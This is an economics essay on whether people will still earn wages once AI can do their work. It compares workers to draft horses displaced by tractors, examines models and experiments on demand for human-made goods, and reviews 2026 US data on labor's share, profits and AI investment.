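Farmers as a group might have gained if they had all kept their horses. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a smaller harvest can bring in more money than a larger one. Feeding a quarter of the crops to horses therefore helps hold up prices, but leaving the land unplanted costs less and has the same effect. In 1933 the federal government began paying farmers to plant less, which supported them without requiring anyone to keep horses.

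### Why eating so much didn't protect them

Horses wanted oats but had no money, so the demand for oats came from owners who wanted plowing or hauling done. A 1918 USDA study of cotton farms near Belton, South Carolina, described by Ellenberg, put the cost of mule labor at 21 cents of every dollar farmers spent on producing crops. Only human labor cost more, so the expense of feeding mules gave these farmers a reason to look for a cheaper replacement.

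Most of the feed brought in no money from outside farming. Of the 93 million acres that fed horses and mules in 1915, 79 million supported animals on farms. Some farmers sold feed or horses to others, but many grew oats for their own teams. For them, a tractor meant buying fuel but also having more grain to sell. By 1955, spending on tractors, including new machines, fuel and repairs, made up about 6 percent of farmers' production and living costs.

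A city delivery company bought oats from farmers to feed its horses. The company was the farmers' customer, though an oat grower might have described the horses as valuable customers. When the company replaced its horses with trucks, it stopped buying oats. Its own customers still wanted deliveries, but the money it had spent on feed now went to garages and oil companies.

Wage earners are in a better position than working horses were, because they own their wages and choose how to spend them, but only until an employer replaces them. Those who say the economy will then support them as consumers assume that somebody will supply the money, much as Dinsmore assumed that farmers would keep buying oats for horses they no longer needed.

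Owners showed horses some kindness. Olmstead and Rhode report that many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. That share later rose but never reached half. Most of the decline came from farmers letting old horses die without replacing them. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

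The decline of working horses looks gentler than a similar loss of work might be for people. Breeders controlled how many horses were born, so when horses' work lost value, they mainly bred fewer. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and a fall in wages would affect billions who are already alive.

### Differences in the work that people can do

Many critics of Leontief's comparison point out that people can do more than horses. Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, attributes the horse's decline to extreme specialization. Horses provided only physical force, so a better source of force could replace almost all of them. Low-skilled workers today usually combine physical, mental and emotional skills, and can move between many jobs. In the wage data Horton uses, light-truck drivers, forklift operators and customer service representatives all earned about $16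 an hour. An accountant who lost work to software would have more trouble than a driver finding another job at the same pay, so Horton thinks the accountant is more like the horse.

The same adaptability supports the optimistic Goldman Sachs forecast that Edwards reports, in which AI displaces 6 to 7 percent of jobs but raises unemployment by only about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. The bank's analysts also note that just 40 percent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. These are good reasons to expect people to fare better under partial automation than horses did when tractors arrived. But displaced drivers can't keep forklift work or any new occupation for long if machines can do those jobs at least as cheaply. Horses also found new work in the railway age, then lost it when trucks could do it too.

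According to DeLong, a more basic difference is that every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it. The tractor replaced the horse but still needed a driver, which helps explain why it could make the horse worthless and the farmer more productive. DeLong worries that machines are now beginning to replace the brain as well.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok 2025) makes the most detailed case that people will avoid the horse's fate. Tabarrok argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at everything horses did, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so people and AI can specialize and trade. Tabarrok also argues that better technology and more equipment will make people more productive, whereas horses couldn't use tractors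 to do more work.

The history fits the first argument badly. For decades, engines were much better at some farm tasks than at others, which is why so many farms kept both horses and tractors. Olmstead and Rhode describe the two as imperfect substitutes during the first decades of the switch to tractors. A long series of improvements, such as the Farmall tractor and rubber tires, made the engine a nearly complete replacement. So the fact that AI and people are imperfect substitutes today is weak evidence about whether they will remain so.

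Horses had also benefited from technology for centuries. Canals, railways and better farm equipment made their work more valuable, and selective breeding made them heavier and stronger. People can use a far wider range of tools than horses can, so Tabarrok is right that people have more to gain from technology, as long as owners still find it worthwhile to equip them.

Some of this difference would survive full automation, but the gains from specializing might not be enough to live on, as with the loaves and circuit boards. Tabarrok acknowledges that the argument is not a mathematical deduction and could fail, for example if robots became close substitutes for people without adding much to growth or incomes.

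### Living on other people's preferences

Finally, Tabarrok argues that people will receive the extra income from AI because they own the systems, and expects them to spend much of it on goods and services that other people provide. Most of the extra income from mechanized farming and transport, by contrast, went to things that horses couldn't provide.

This argument combines a claim about who receives the income with a claim about what they will buy. Under full automation, people would not be cheaper than machines, so owners would need another reason to buy from them, such as wanting a person to have done the work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider the wish for human contact the biggest barrier to a fully automated economy. They reject the more common argument that people will always have work because human wants are unlimited. They point out that demand for transport grew enormously in the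 twentieth century and did almost nothing for horses.

Horses now depend on a preference of this kind. Nobody needs them for transport, but people enjoy riding them and watching them race, and a tractor can't replace a horse for either. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, dates the low point in their numbers to the 1950s and reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003, including those kept off farms. That is about a third of the 1910 total of horses and mules, in a country with three times as many people. Other surveys give much lower figures. According to USDA, farms alone had about 3.9 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys in 2012, compared with 2.9 million in 1959, though the definition of a farm has changed.

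Horses have recovered from their lowest point, and many probably live more comfortably than a plow horse did. But they still have no economic standing of their own, and an owner who loses interest or can no longer afford the feed can sell them. People whose customers prefer to buy from a human are in a stronger position, because they keep their pay and can look for other customers. Their pay still depends on other people having both that preference and the money.

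### Differences in what people can own

The remaining differences between people and horses don't depend on demand for human work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasize that people, unlike horses, can own capital, and that they own, directly or indirectly, all the private wealth in capitalist societies. People can also vote to share the income from that wealth, and can revolt if governments ignore them.

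If every farm horse in 1915 had owned the three acres that fed it, and the courts had enforced its title, a tractor could still have taken the horse's job, but the horse would still have had its oats. If better seed or fertilizer had doubled the yield, the horse could have eaten half the crop and sold the rest. It would have become a consumer in the economic sense, and its consumption would no longer have depended on the value of its work.

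Now suppose the horse owned nothing, and farmers promised to keep feeding it because doing so was good for the oat market. Its food would depend on farmers keeping a promise that cost each of them money. Both horses would eat the same amount at first, so someone who looked only at consumption could not tell them apart.

People could still own property after full automation, which could make that property much more valuable. But this advantage over horses is smaller for people who own little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has owned almost nothing in every known society, generally little more than 5 percent of total wealth. DeLong asks what will happen to "those who do not own property" in a world where human work is no longer worth its cost. They would differ from horses mainly in their political rights, which could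 give them an income only if they managed to use them.

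## Spending data and experiments: whether people keep paying for human work

People might go on paying one another for work that machines could do. Economists call a good human-intrinsic if its value to the buyer depends on a person having provided it. At a live concert, for example, a robot might play every note as well as a pianist, but an audience that wanted to hear a pianist would still feel cheated. Even full automation can't replace the person in such goods. If people want enough of them, consumer demand could support wages even when nobody's work is necessary.

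This is a better argument than the usual one about customers, because the buyers get something for their money that they can't get from a machine.

### How a mild preference could dominate spending

Trammell works out the idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

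where e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people can live well without any human services. A little more of either good adds less satisfaction the more of it a person already has. The rate is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for services. Buyers adjust their spending until prices are proportional to these rates, so

labor's share of spending = Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

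Machines can multiply, but there is only one worker per person, so L stays at 1.

| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of a little more machine goods | Value of a little more human services | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

When machine output doubles from 5 to 10, its price relative to human services falls by more than 99 percent, so people spend far less on machine output while buying twice as much of it. They then spend nearly all their money on one another's services, although they never liked those services very much.

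The standard growth models in which labor's share of income falls toward zero leave out the possibility that consumers will still want some things from people, because they combine all output into a single good. If machines can make that good alone, people have no special role. Trammell suggests modeling machines and consumer goods separately, since robots might build robots without human help while consumers still want some human-made goods and services.

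The percentages in the table are shares of consumer spending, not national income. If owners reinvest 80 percent of national income in machines that other machines build, a 52 percent share of consumer spending is only about 10 percent of national income.

### What people buy as they get richer

In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2 percent are. As food became cheap and people could eat only so much, spending and jobs moved first to manufacturing and then to services. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects AI to cause a similar move into the "relational sector". This includes the arts, care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts, where contact with a person is part of what the customer pays for.

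Imas relies on research by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who used household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. They asked whether spending moves between sectors because prices change or because richer people want different things. Imas reports that rising income explains over 75 percent of the shift. In a Dartmouth College press release, *Income drives the economy, not prices* (2021), Comin puts the role of preferences higher, at over 90 percent. Both figures support Imas's view that people don't simply buy more of whatever becomes cheap.

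But the research covers all services, including insurance, telecommunications and finance. Someone who spends an extra $50 a month on streaming and cloud storage has shifted toward services without paying for contact with another person. Even increased spending on schools and hospitals doesn't show how much people value a human teacher or nurse, because people couldn't get teaching or nursing any other way.

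Imas's evidence from household budgets has the same problem. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas estimates that relational services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But if a nurse's visit costs $100 and a machine can provide equally good care for $10, a patient will hire the nurse only if having a person there is worth at least $90 extra. Today's spending shows that the whole visit is worth at least $100 to the patient, but not how much of that value comes from having a person there.

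Imas's example of Starbucks is more useful because the company could choose whether to automate. It tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said customers stayed because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. Only the notes clearly depend on a person, and the baristas also make coffee, so the example still doesn't isolate the value of human contact.

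*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer 2018) measures something closer to demand for labor by tracing the wages paid along the supply chains of some 400 American goods and services and linking them to household spending. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive products. By itself, this pattern would raise labor's share of national income as a country grew richer.

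But equipment was also getting cheaper relative to consumer goods, by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and 6 percent a year afterward. Hubmer estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, contrary to most earlier work, so cheaper equipment lowers labor's share. In Hubmer's model, richer people's taste for labor-intensive products roughly offset this effect until the early 1980s. After that, cheaper equipment had the larger effect and labor's share fell, even though the technology was still far from replacing everyone.

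### What people pay when they know who made it

Experiments can separate the value of a product from the value of its maker, since a researcher can show two people the same painting and tell only one of them that a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarizes many such studies. People like a painting less and rate it as less beautiful and less valuable when they think a machine made it, and studies of music have found similar effects. The usual explanations are that people value effort, a connection with the maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind.

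In a survey described in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but it is less clear that they would actually do so. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this with real incentives in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They gave 654 people a short story labeled as either human-written or AI-generated, and asked how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent about as long reading it and were willing to pay and work about as much to finish it as those who saw the human label.

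The premium for human work can also depend on whether people see AI work beside it. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. Participants generally couldn't tell which was which. They valued images labeled human-made more highly only when they saw them next to ones labeled AI-made. An artist might therefore do better in a gallery that also sells AI art than in a shop where buyers don't think about AI.

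Evidence from actual sales is mixed. Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025) used data on more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers to study an online image marketplace before and after it allowed AI images, which it labeled. Buyers substituted AI images for human ones, and weaker sellers lost business. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, typical buyers were writers or businesses that needed a picture for an article or pamphlet, and such buyers have little reason to care about the artist.

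Video game players may care more. Hunt (2026), in *A new study attempts to prove gamers aren't sold on AI*, reports that the research firm Game Oracle linked AI use to serious declines in sales for established studios but not for amateurs. Studios that use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect sales. Players may also take AI as a sign of careless work, and if so, their preference would disappear once they expected machines to make better games.

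### The value of having what others can't

Imas thinks that demand for human work will keep growing because people want things that others want and can't have. That desire is hard to satisfy, since a person can always try to get further ahead. The main evidence comes from four experiments in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2022).

In the first experiment, 118 people recruited through a university could bid for a custom T-shirt with $15 they had just earned. The experimenter drew a price at random, and everyone who had bid more than that bought a shirt at that price, so nobody was competing for a limited number of shirts. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from bidding. The median bid was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

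Another experiment, with 274 people, auctioned a single T-shirt in each session. Barring people at random from bidding raised the average bid by 78 cents, a large increase when bids averaged $1.41 overall. Barring the people who wanted the shirt least had a much smaller effect, which suggests that bidders enjoyed getting something that someone else might have wanted more. In an online experiment, 100 participants stated what they would pay for an art print. The median was 50 percent higher if only 60 of them, chosen at random, would have a chance to buy it. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off.

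The experiments involved small amounts of money, but they were well designed and support the claim that people value exclusivity. They don't show that people value human work, because the T-shirt was the same in every session and became more valuable without anyone putting more work into it. Imas and Madarász mention limited-edition sneakers that sell for 800 to 1,000 percent more than similar pairs. A company with automated factories could limit its production in the same way, and the extra money would go to its owners.

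In a newer experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints with different descriptions of how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated art. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work seem easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

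Those percentages measure the gain from exclusivity, not how much more people pay for human-made art. If both kinds of print sell for $10 when there are many copies, the only copy of a human-made print would sell for $14.40 and the only copy of an AI-made print for $12.10. If the AI print started at $12 instead, its only copy would sell for $14.52, slightly more than the human one. Imas's essay gives neither the starting prices nor the number of participants, so the result is hard to apply more widely. It does suggest that exclusivity adds more value when a human made the work, but that it also adds value to machine-made goods.

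### Albrecht's floor

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) argues that demand for human labor across the whole economy would reach zero only if nothing people bought included wages from any stage of production. The price of a cup of coffee, for example, includes wages for the barista, the roaster, the trucker and the farmer. The condition would also have to hold for whatever people buy with the money that AI saves them.

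Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of spending completely. The other 15 percent goes to things such as elder care, teaching in person and live performance, with labor making up at least 30 percent of their value. Labor's share of the economy is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent

The arithmetic is correct, but Albrecht assumes both the 15 percent and the 30 percent. If people spent 2 percent of their money on such things instead of 15, the floor would be 0.6 percent. Albrecht's list also includes surgery and skilled trades, which under full automation would involve human labor only if customers insisted on it.

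Albrecht argues that automation can leave plenty of room for workers, noting that labor receives 67 percent of the value added in the most software-intensive American industries and 55 percent in the least. This is useful evidence about software, but software has needed people to write it and make decisions with it, so we can't infer from these figures what happens when machines do both.

As in the growth models, a small share of a much larger output could still provide good wages. Workers who now receive 60 out of an output of 100 would earn more than that from a 4.5 percent share once output passed 1,333. Owners would then have about 1,273, compared with 40 today. Trammell notes, however, that a labor share below about 5 percent would do little to prevent a concentration of influence over the future. Albrecht and Trammell could both be right, since Albrecht mainly argues that labor's share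 won't reach zero.

### What else people might buy

Trammell concludes that the share will probably approach zero, despite the example in which it rises to 99 percent. Machines can't multiply people's time, but they can't multiply natural beaches, historical artifacts, minerals or clear flight paths for private jets either. A patent can also keep a new product scarce for years. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

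Some machine-made goods also stay valuable as they become plentiful. In a war or a lawsuit, each side wants more weapons or better lawyers than the other, so even after both sides double what they have, adding more is nearly as useful as before. People may also want longer lives, new inventions or charitable projects almost without limit. One of Trammell's examples is a utilitarian who can turn machines into happy artificial minds and always wants more of them.

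Even a weak desire of this kind changes the result. Suppose people have a use for machine output that is always worth 0.1 points per unit, a hundredth of what the first bit of ordinary machine goods is worth.

| Machine output per person | Labor's share in the original example | Labor's share with the additional use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 4% |

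Labor's share now rises at first and later falls. Its long-run level depends on what very rich people want after they have nearly everything else, and hardly anyone alive today is rich enough to provide evidence of that.

Human services also take up the buyer's time. If an hour of machine-made entertainment becomes more enjoyable than an hour at a concert, people will skip the concert even if the tickets are free. Trammell compares this to riding a slow, bumpy horse to work, which most people wouldn't do at any price once the novelty wore off. Appetite and space at home are also limited, so a meal cooked by a person leaves less room for a better one, and a handmade chair takes the place of a more comfortable one. The objection is weaker for services that save the buyer time, such as childcare, although parents would still hire a human nanny only if they preferred one to an excellent robot.

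The most general objection is that machines will also make new kinds of goods. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20 percent today. If the only alternative had been ever larger quantities of 7Up, people would have grown tired of 7Up, and Coke's share would have risen just as labor's share does in the formula. Instead, companies kept inventing new drinks, and Coke's share fell even though its maker could limit supply to the most profitable level, which workers as a whole cannot do.

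Trammell also imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually spend all their money on songs, because they could use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, while a song would always take a singer's time. Today, almost none of the world's income goes to singers, because people have invented cars, phones and much else to spend it on.

The soda comparison is imperfect because a new soda can easily replace an old one, while a machine may be a poor replacement for a friend or a favorite athlete. Trammell acknowledges that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch machines play, although the machines play better. But spectators may like human players as much as ever and still spend most of their money on things unrelated to chess, so the objection doesn't require anyone to prefer machine chess.

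Finally, people who want status can buy sports teams, found rocket companies or try to move up the list of the richest people, instead of seeking it by hiring other people. Those who compete by investing will tend to become richer than those who spend their money on handmade furniture and large staffs, so a growing share of the world's wealth will belong to people who prefer to invest. In principle, two people competing to own the most machines could push capital's share of income close to 100 percent.

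### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

Imas concedes that labor's share may well fall, but claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy and that it includes much more than artists and performers. Imas also argues that we can learn about a richer future from what rich people buy now, and points to billionaires' purchases of handmade clothes, original art and carefully prepared food.

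In a comment under the essay, Trammell replied that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human-made goods ever since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. People must have spent the money on new products instead. What billionaires buy today may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy if they become that rich.

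Imas objected that medieval buyers couldn't choose between an artisan's work and cheap automated goods. Rich people today have that choice and still favor things with a human element. Imas also considered performers too narrow a measure, since nurses and teachers sell human contact too.

Imas is right that performers are a small part of the category, and if all of nursing and teaching counts, spending on human services has grown a lot. But most of that growth came when a person was the only possible provider. Trammell's argument about new products doesn't depend on how broad the category is. It seems stronger than Imas's for the distant future, but weaker for the years when machines do parts of a job and people still do the personal part.

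Photography separated a human service from its practical purpose. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes how it replaced painted portraits. By the 1850s, Parisian studios were producing thousands of likenesses that only a painter could have made a few years earlier, and many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Painting still flourished, as Impressionists and later artists did things a camera could not. Imas finds this encouraging. It suggests that human art will survive, but also that many customers had wanted a likeness more than a painter. The displaced painters could at least become photographers, because a camera still needed someone to operate it.

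### Who would pay whom

People who own no machines could earn a living by selling human services only if machine owners bought enough of those services. A barber and a teacher can trade haircuts for lessons, but to buy bread from an automated bakery, they need money from someone who has a claim on what machines produce. Without transfers or loans, non-owners as a group can buy only as much from owners as owners buy from them.

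Trammell's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 people and 500 units of machine output, and each person can provide one unit of human services. The table compares three cases. In the first, one person owns all the machines and wants only the goods in the original formula. In the second, the same owner also values additional machine output at 0.1 points per unit, perhaps to keep building a larger fortune. In the third, everyone has that additional desire and owns an equal share of the machines.

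| | One owner, original wants | One owner who always wants more | Equal owners who always want more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of the value of all output | 52% | under 1% | 42% |
| Price of one unit of services, in machine goods | 5.5 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| Services that each owner consumes | 78 | 6 | 1 |
| Machine goods that each non-owner consumes | 4.2 | 0.002 | – |

In the first case, the 99 non-owners live almost as well as they would if everyone owned an equal share, but they spend more than three-quarters of their working time serving one person. The owner barely benefits from the seventy-eighth servant, and hires that many only because the formula includes no better use for the money. In the second case, the owner has a better use for the money and wants the services of only about six people. The 99 non-owners compete to provide those services in return for machine goods they badly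 need, so the price of human services collapses, even though the owner likes human services exactly as much as in the first case.

The exact numbers mean little, and people that poor would try to grow their own food. But the difference between the second and third columns is important because it comes entirely from who owns the machines. When a few people own them, wages depend on how much those few want to be served by other people.

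Buyers also need to have met their other needs before they spend on human services. At the prices in Trammell's original example with five units of machine goods per person, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services. When inequality rises, extra spending by richer people does not necessarily make up for the loss of these customers. Hubmer estimates that growing inequality in American spending has, on balance, slightly raised demand for labor-intensive goods, but that growth in average income has had at least ten times the effect.

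The income might also go to very few workers. Imas cites people paying $6,500 to see Taylor Swift as evidence that audiences want the human performer, but such a star can sell tickets to tens of thousands of people in one evening. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep labor's share above zero while everyone else's wages shrink as a fraction of the economy. Care and teaching would spread the income more widely, since a carer can look after only a few people at a time.

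People who provide such services would have some bargaining power, because a client who wants human company can't replace them all with machines. But the client can usually replace one of them with another person. A singer whom millions of fans want to hear can set their own price, whereas a companion to one rich family has to compete with everyone else who needs the job.

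## Current economic data: who earns, who spends and what AI has changed

Human labor is still necessary in late 2026. American businesses used slightly more hours of work in the second quarter than a year earlier, and new unemployment claims were at their lowest in decades the week International Business Times published *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Current data can show whether income is moving away from workers and whether sales have suffered, but they can't yet test what would happen under full automation.

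### Labor's share and the tariff problem

Labor received 52.8 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The labor share index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent.

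A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the economy, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. This share is lower than the other measure partly because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work, which the other measure includes.

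Labor's share can fall while wages rise, as in the growth models, but wages did not rise after inflation over the past year. In the year to the second quarter, hourly pay and benefits grew by 3.7 percent but fell by 0.1 percent after inflation. Hours worked grew by 0.2 percent, so workers as a group could buy about as much as a year earlier, while businesses produced 2.5 percent more.

Much of the difference went to profits. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) puts after-tax corporate profits at 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000.

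The timing of the recent rise in the profit share does not fit well with AI as its cause. Among companies outside finance, the share rose by about five percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, before most firms had done much with AI. Labor's share then recovered two of those points in 2024 and 2025, as AI was spreading. These figures come from *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' pay.

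Import duties also distort the official labor share. Suppose workers receive $55 of a $100 output, owners receive $37, and the government collects $8 in duties and sales taxes. Labor's share is 55 percent of output, or about 60 percent of the $92 that goes to workers and owners. If duties then add $2 to prices and workers' and owners' incomes stay the same, labor's share of output falls to 54 percent, even though the split between workers and owners has not changed.

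In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes these taxes from the calculation. On this measure, labor's share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022 but has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Prakken's correction is sound, and it removes most of the case for an AI effect through the first quarter of 2026, when his data end. The official share has since dropped by about another percentage point, and it is too early to tell how much of that drop would remain after the same correction.

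### Where households get their money

Pay is still by far the largest source of household income in the United States. The figures below come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis series *Compensation of employees, received* (2026), *Personal current transfer receipts* (2026) and *Personal income receipts on assets* (2026).

| Source | Annual rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits from employers | $15.9 trillion |
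| Transfers, such as Social Security and Medicare | $5.1 trillion |
| Interest | $2.0 trillion |

Dividends, rent and the earnings of people who run their own businesses come on top of this. Transfers are already almost a third as large as pay, and they grew by 9 percent during 2025. Millions of Americans, most of them retired, are thus consumers without being workers. (Part of this money never passes through their hands, because Medicare pays hospitals directly.)

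This shows that a large economy can support many people who don't work, but that support might not survive if everyone else lost their wages, because taxes on wages pay for most of Social Security. To keep paying pensions, a government would then have to collect the money from owners instead.

Capital income reaches far fewer people than wages do. In mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the wealthiest tenth of households owned about 87 percent of the stocks and mutual funds held by households, and the poorer half owned about 1 percent. Pension plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately, spread ownership somewhat more widely. Even so, the poorer half has only about 2.5 percent of all household wealth, so most of these people would lose nearly everything they live on, apart from transfers, if they lost their wages.

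### How much the richest tenth buys

Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated that the highest-income 10 percent of households did about 49 percent of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Newspapers have repeated the figure widely, often as proof that the economy no longer depends on ordinary customers.

Nobody observes this number directly, so Moody's uses data on income and wealth to estimate how much each group saves, and treats the rest of its income as spending. The result depends heavily on the saving estimate. Suppose households have $100 of income after tax and together save $4, which is close to the actual rate, and the richest tenth receives $45 of the income. If this group does all the saving, it spends $41 of the $96 total, or 43 percent. If it instead saves $12 while other households spend $8 more than their income, total saving is still $4,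 but the richest tenth spends only $33, or 34 percent of the total.

The government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, which asks people what they bought, puts the top tenth's share of spending at only about a quarter. That is probably too low, because rich people are harder to recruit for surveys and respondents leave out much of what they buy. But the gap between the two methods is too wide for forgetfulness alone to explain. In the spending figures that Imas uses, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. Even if the three fifths in between had spent as little as the poorest, the richest fifth would have accounted for only 52 percent of the total, so the richest tenth could hardly account for half on that evidence. The true share is probably between a quarter and a half, and a more precise estimate seems unjustified.

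The difference affects whether sales can hold up. Suppose the other nine-tenths of households cut their spending by 10 percent. If the richest tenth does 49 percent of the spending, it can make up the loss by spending about 10 percent more. If it does 25 percent, it has to spend 30 percent more.

The richest tenth by income differs from the owners in the demand models because it includes many doctors, lawyers, managers and software engineers who live mainly on their salaries. Their spending could keep shops busy while other people's wages weaken, but it would not last if their own jobs were automated.

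Sales have held up so far. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, with investment and consumer spending both contributing. Purchases by consumers and private investors, excluding inventories, grew at a rate of 5.8 percent. Labor's share reached its new low in the same quarter.

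Consumer spending was weaker in October. It rose by $63.8 billion from September at an annual rate, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) shows no growth after inflation. Households saved only 4.1 percent of their after-tax income, so many could not keep up their spending for long if their pay fell. One flat month means little, though, and income after inflation rose by 0.5 percent in October.

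### Where AI spending appears in the accounts

National accounts classify AI spending by who buys what. A data center and its chips count as investment, while a household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption. When a law firm pays for AI to review contracts, the payment counts as a business cost and enters GDP only through the price of the legal services the firm sells to final customers.

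Investment is by far the most visible of the three. Data centers and their equipment now cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Spending above the earlier trend accounts for about 1.3 percent of GDP. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that this extra spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

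Imports explain most of the gap. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment (I) rises by $100 and net exports (NX) fall by $100, so GDP does not change. The order supports workers and shareholders in Taiwan. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the additional equipment and construction is imported. In the model, the Federal Reserve also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other spending, such as house building.

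The boom also raises consumption, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more. Including this spending doubles Furman's estimate of the total effect to about 0.6 percent of GDP, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. Furman stresses that these results come from a single model. They also leave out any productivity gains.

EPI separates the same two effects more simply. In the first half of 2025, investment in data centers, computers, software and research added about 0.35 percentage points more to annual growth than it had on average between 2007 and 2019. Some of this was imported too, so the true contribution was smaller. For the stock market, EPI uses a standard estimate that people spend about two cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, so if share prices fell by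 a quarter, from about 40 times company earnings to 30 times, households would lose $10 trillion and cut their spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP.

The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, since Furman estimates how much the boom has added and EPI estimates how much a fall in share prices would take away. But both find that spending out of stock-market gains has mattered at least as much as the data centers. That spending comes from people, though mostly from the small group that owns most of the shares. Investment demand doesn't require a consumer at the moment of purchase, since a company can order $1 billion worth of chips before anyone has bought what the chips will produce.

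Companies that borrow to build AI can't go without customers indefinitely, because they have to repay their lenders. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects more than $800 billion for 2026. That would be the first time their investment exceeded the cash their businesses bring in. EPI found that companies paid for the buildout mostly out of profits up to 2025. They now rely more on lessors, private lenders and outside investors, who all expect future revenue. This revenue can come from other companies as well as from households, but if it comes from neither, the investment will stop.

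In Imas's model, once labor's share of income has collapsed, investment can make up for lost consumer spending and prevent a slump only if it exceeds half of output. American private investment is still below a fifth of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned AI buildout would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than the railroads or the highways took in their time. By Furman's figures, private investment outside data centers and computing and communications equipment is now 16.1 percent of GDP, 0.7 percentage points less than in 2023–24.

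AI's effects on work are much harder to find than its effects on investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It finds some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and small, mixed effects on the labor market as a whole. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of that improvement began before generative AI spread. Carollo, Crane and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June, and think most of the transition is probably still to come.

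### Three cents for a dollar of freelance work

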